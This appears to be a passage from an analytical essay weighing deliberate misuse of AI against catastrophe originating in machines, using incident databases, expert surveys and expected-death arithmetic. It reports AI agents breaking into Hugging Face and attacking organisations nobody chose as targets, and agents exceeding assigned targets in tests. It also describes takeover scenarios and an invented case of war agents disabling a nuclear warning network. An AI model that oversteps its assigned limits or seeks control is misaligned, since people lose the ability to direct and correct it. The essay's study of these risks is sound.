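Databases of AI incidents cover much more than war. *Whose Risks Count?*, by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), combines three public databases into a collection of 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They used language models to sort the incidents by type of risk and checked a sample of 100 against a human's labels. Malicious actors and misuse account for 43% of the incidents, and failures and limitations of AI systems for 13%.

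The ratio reverses in a different sample from the same collection. To study whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI causes, Allmendinger and colleagues also selected 1,901 incidents that they could match to filings of companies registered with the American securities regulator. In that group, misuse falls to 8% and system failures rise to 30%. One reason is that for 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the records don't identify any organisation that provided or deployed the AI. It is easier to identify the maker of a car that crashes than the program a swindler used, which he has no reason to disclose.

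Allmendinger and colleagues also labelled each incident as misuse or as harm from using a system for its intended purpose, but they do not report how many incidents got each label. Those counts would be a poor guide for comparing the two dangers in war anyway, because the label depends on what the provider says the system is for, and people can commit atrocities with a weapon used exactly as its maker intended.

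Most recorded misuse has little to do with weapons. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* analyses the AI Incident Database, one of the three sources that Allmendinger and colleagues used, and classes about half of the incidents as intentional. The vast majority of incidents in its malicious actors category involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the AI systems in the database is making deepfake videos. If Allmendinger and colleagues' larger collection is similar, its 43% figure mainly reflects fraud and scams.

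War barely appears in such data. The databases depend on news coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies. Two-thirds of the 9,001 incidents come from a news monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Allmendinger and colleagues kept a report from this monitor only if its summary said that AI had contributed to a harm, so the collection omits strikes by an army that keeps its targeting software secret. They also counted a continuous episode as one incident, so a bombing campaign that kills thousands could count once, the same as Google's Gemini chatbot telling a student to die in 2024.

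*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that a database probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even if it counts some incidents twice, because so many harms go unreported. But the counts for the two dangers can't show which is larger unless both are too low by about the same proportion. In war, the proportions probably differ, because survivors can often see that an army attacked them but not whether its software made a mistake.

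Near misses are another gap. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missile launches that had not happened, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The event did no harm, but we can learn more about the risk of nuclear war from it than from many scams. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events. The OECD's monitor lists possible harms separately as hazards, and Allmendinger and colleagues left those hazards out. Sidhu, Scholefield, Annan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, treat the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an unsolved problem.

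The sorting itself is a smaller worry. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), researchers compared eight language models with two experts on only ten incidents. The check by Allmendinger and colleagues was larger and found close agreement. Their labels also include a military category and record whether a person approved each of the system's acts. Someone could use the public data to compare military incidents with and without human approval, though the data would not include secret strikes.

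### What experts expect

Past events are weak evidence about catastrophes that haven't happened, so researchers have asked experts about them. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the answers that 75 researchers in AI safety and governance gave in August 2020. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause.

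In three of the scenarios, AI systems pursue goals nobody wanted them to have. A single hostile system might take over the world, many systems might learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically, or systems might pursue easily measured goals while people gradually lose control of the future. The other two scenarios involve deliberate human acts. One is a war that would not have become a catastrophe without AI, and the other is misuse of AI outside such a war.

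The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, so none stood out. The median researcher gave the three machine scenarios 50% in total, but there were only two human scenarios. If Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had split misuse into three kinds, the human total might have been larger. The researchers also disagreed widely, and each scenario received 70% or more from at least one of them. They rated their own confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

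These answers are now mainly of historical interest, since the researchers gave them two years before ChatGPT appeared. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if nobody took new precautions and then if governments and companies took cost-effective ones.

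| Risk | Without new precautions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI for weapons, cyberattacks or mass harm | 21% | 12% |
| AI has dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI pursues goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition leads developers or states to release unsafe AI | 17% | 7% |

Deliberate use is ahead of misaligned goals in both columns, but not by enough to show which danger is greater. The margin of error on the 21% runs from about 15% to 28%, which includes 17%. The dangerous capabilities category could also count toward either danger because, as Saeri and colleagues explain, it covers mass harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accident, whereas the weapons category requires a person to wield the AI. If most of the danger from such capabilities came from machines acting on their own, the order would reverse.

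The percentages also cover catastrophes without mass death. More than a million deaths would count as a catastrophe, but so would financial losses above $100 billion or the collapse of democracy around the world. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and people may be especially worried about what they study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often consider extreme outcomes more likely than successful forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a much larger catastrophe, one that kills 800 million people, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The experts also answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

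The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also appeared before the break-in. It groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. It describes the evidence for each group but does not rank the groups by expected deaths.

### Normal technology, or two dangers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known sceptics about catastrophe originating in machines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They take misuse seriously but think most defences against it belong outside the model, because a model asked to write a persuasive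 email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis. Their argument also depends partly on businesses having good reasons not to deploy unreliable systems, and an army that is losing a war has weaker reasons to wait.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is sceptical for other reasons. He argues that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as a social species. He expects engineers to build safe objectives into whatever replaces today's models. His point about domination is close to Steven Pinker's and has the same weakness, since a machine can cause a disaster without wanting power. His doubts about language models are a better reason to expect less danger from machines, but only if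 a system must be generally intelligent to do great harm, and the Soviet warning system of 1983 was dangerous without being generally intelligent.

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, think both dangers are real. At the Nobel banquet in December 2024, Hinton warned that people might use AI to create viruses and to build weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. He also warned that nobody knows whether people can stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Bengio's essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023) considers both destructive systems that people build on purpose and those they build by accident.

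None of these five denies that people will misuse AI, but they disagree, mainly about whether machines that escape control are also a serious danger. The break-ins of 2026 weaken the case for dismissing that danger, because agents attacked organisations that nobody had chosen as targets. But the agents didn't kill anyone or take lasting control of anything, so a sceptic can reasonably describe the break-ins as the kind of security failure that engineers know how to reduce.

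### Multiplying deaths by probability

One way to compare a rare catastrophe with a steady harm is to calculate its *expected toll*, the number of deaths it would cause multiplied by its yearly probability. Suppose that deliberate use of AI kills 10,000 people every year, and that a catastrophe originating in machines would kill 100 million but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The catastrophe's expected toll is 100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000 deaths a year, the same as for deliberate use.

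All of these numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to the probability. At 1 in 1,000, the machine's expected toll is ten times that of deliberate use, and at 1 in 100,000 it is a tenth. We can't learn from experience which figure is right. With a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, about 99 centuries in 100 would pass without a catastrophe, and people who counted the dead afterward would conclude that deliberate use had been almost the whole problem. At the usual 95% level of confidence, seventy years without such a catastrophe rule out only a yearly chance above about 4%. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without one.

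The estimates from the Delphi study don't show which danger is greater either. A 17% chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI over five years is about 3.7% a year. If every such catastrophe killed a million people, the expected toll would be about 37,000 deaths a year, well above the 10,000 for deliberate use. If one in ten did and the rest caused only financial or political damage, the toll would be about 3,700. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts how many of the catastrophes they had in mind would kill people.

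### Comparing extremes with extremes

A more basic fault is that the calculation compares an ordinary year of deliberate use with the worst that machines might do, when deliberate use has a worst case too. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes scenarios in which AI causes or worsens a war that ends in global catastrophe, or helps people with bad values gain complete control over most of humanity. Such extremes have precedents. The Second World War killed more than 50 million people, most of them through deliberate acts, and no machine acting on its own has done anything comparable. However, AI agents have existed for only a few years, whereas people have been able to wage wars for thousands.

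A fairer comparison includes an ordinary death toll and an extreme one for each danger. In this example, an extreme event of either kind kills 100 million people and has a 2 in 10,000 chance of happening each year.

| | Deaths in an ordinary year | Expected deaths from an extreme event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Machine-originated harm | 100 | 20,000 | 20,100 |

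If catastrophes from the two sources are equally likely and equally deadly, deliberate use is the larger danger because its ordinary toll is higher. For the two dangers to be equal, the chance of a catastrophe caused by machines would have to be about 3 in 10,000 a year, one and a half times the chance of one caused by deliberate use. Someone who thinks machines are the greater danger therefore has to argue that they are more likely than people to cause a catastrophe, not merely that they could. People who expect AI systems to become much more capable than humans make this argument. They point out that a government can lose a war or change its mind, whereas nobody may be able to stop a system that outperforms everyone who opposes it.

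The table lists the two extremes separately, but one catastrophe could combine them. Suppose a government orders AI agents to shut down an enemy's power grid during a war. The agents find that the grid shares equipment with the network that warns of nuclear attack, and they disable both. The enemy's leaders can no longer detect incoming missiles, assume an attack has begun and launch their own. One government chose to attack the grid and the other chose to launch, but nobody ordered the agents to disable the warning network. The scenario is invented, but AI agents have already gone beyond their assigned targets in tests.

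If half of the extreme events in the table are of this mixed kind, adding the rows counts them twice. The yearly chance of some extreme event is then 3 in 10,000 rather than 4, and the combined expected toll is 40,100 deaths a year rather than 50,100. A measure that stopped the mixed events would lower the expected toll in each row by 10,000 deaths a year. It could work either by persuading governments not to send such agents against a nuclear power or by making agents that stay on the targets they are given.
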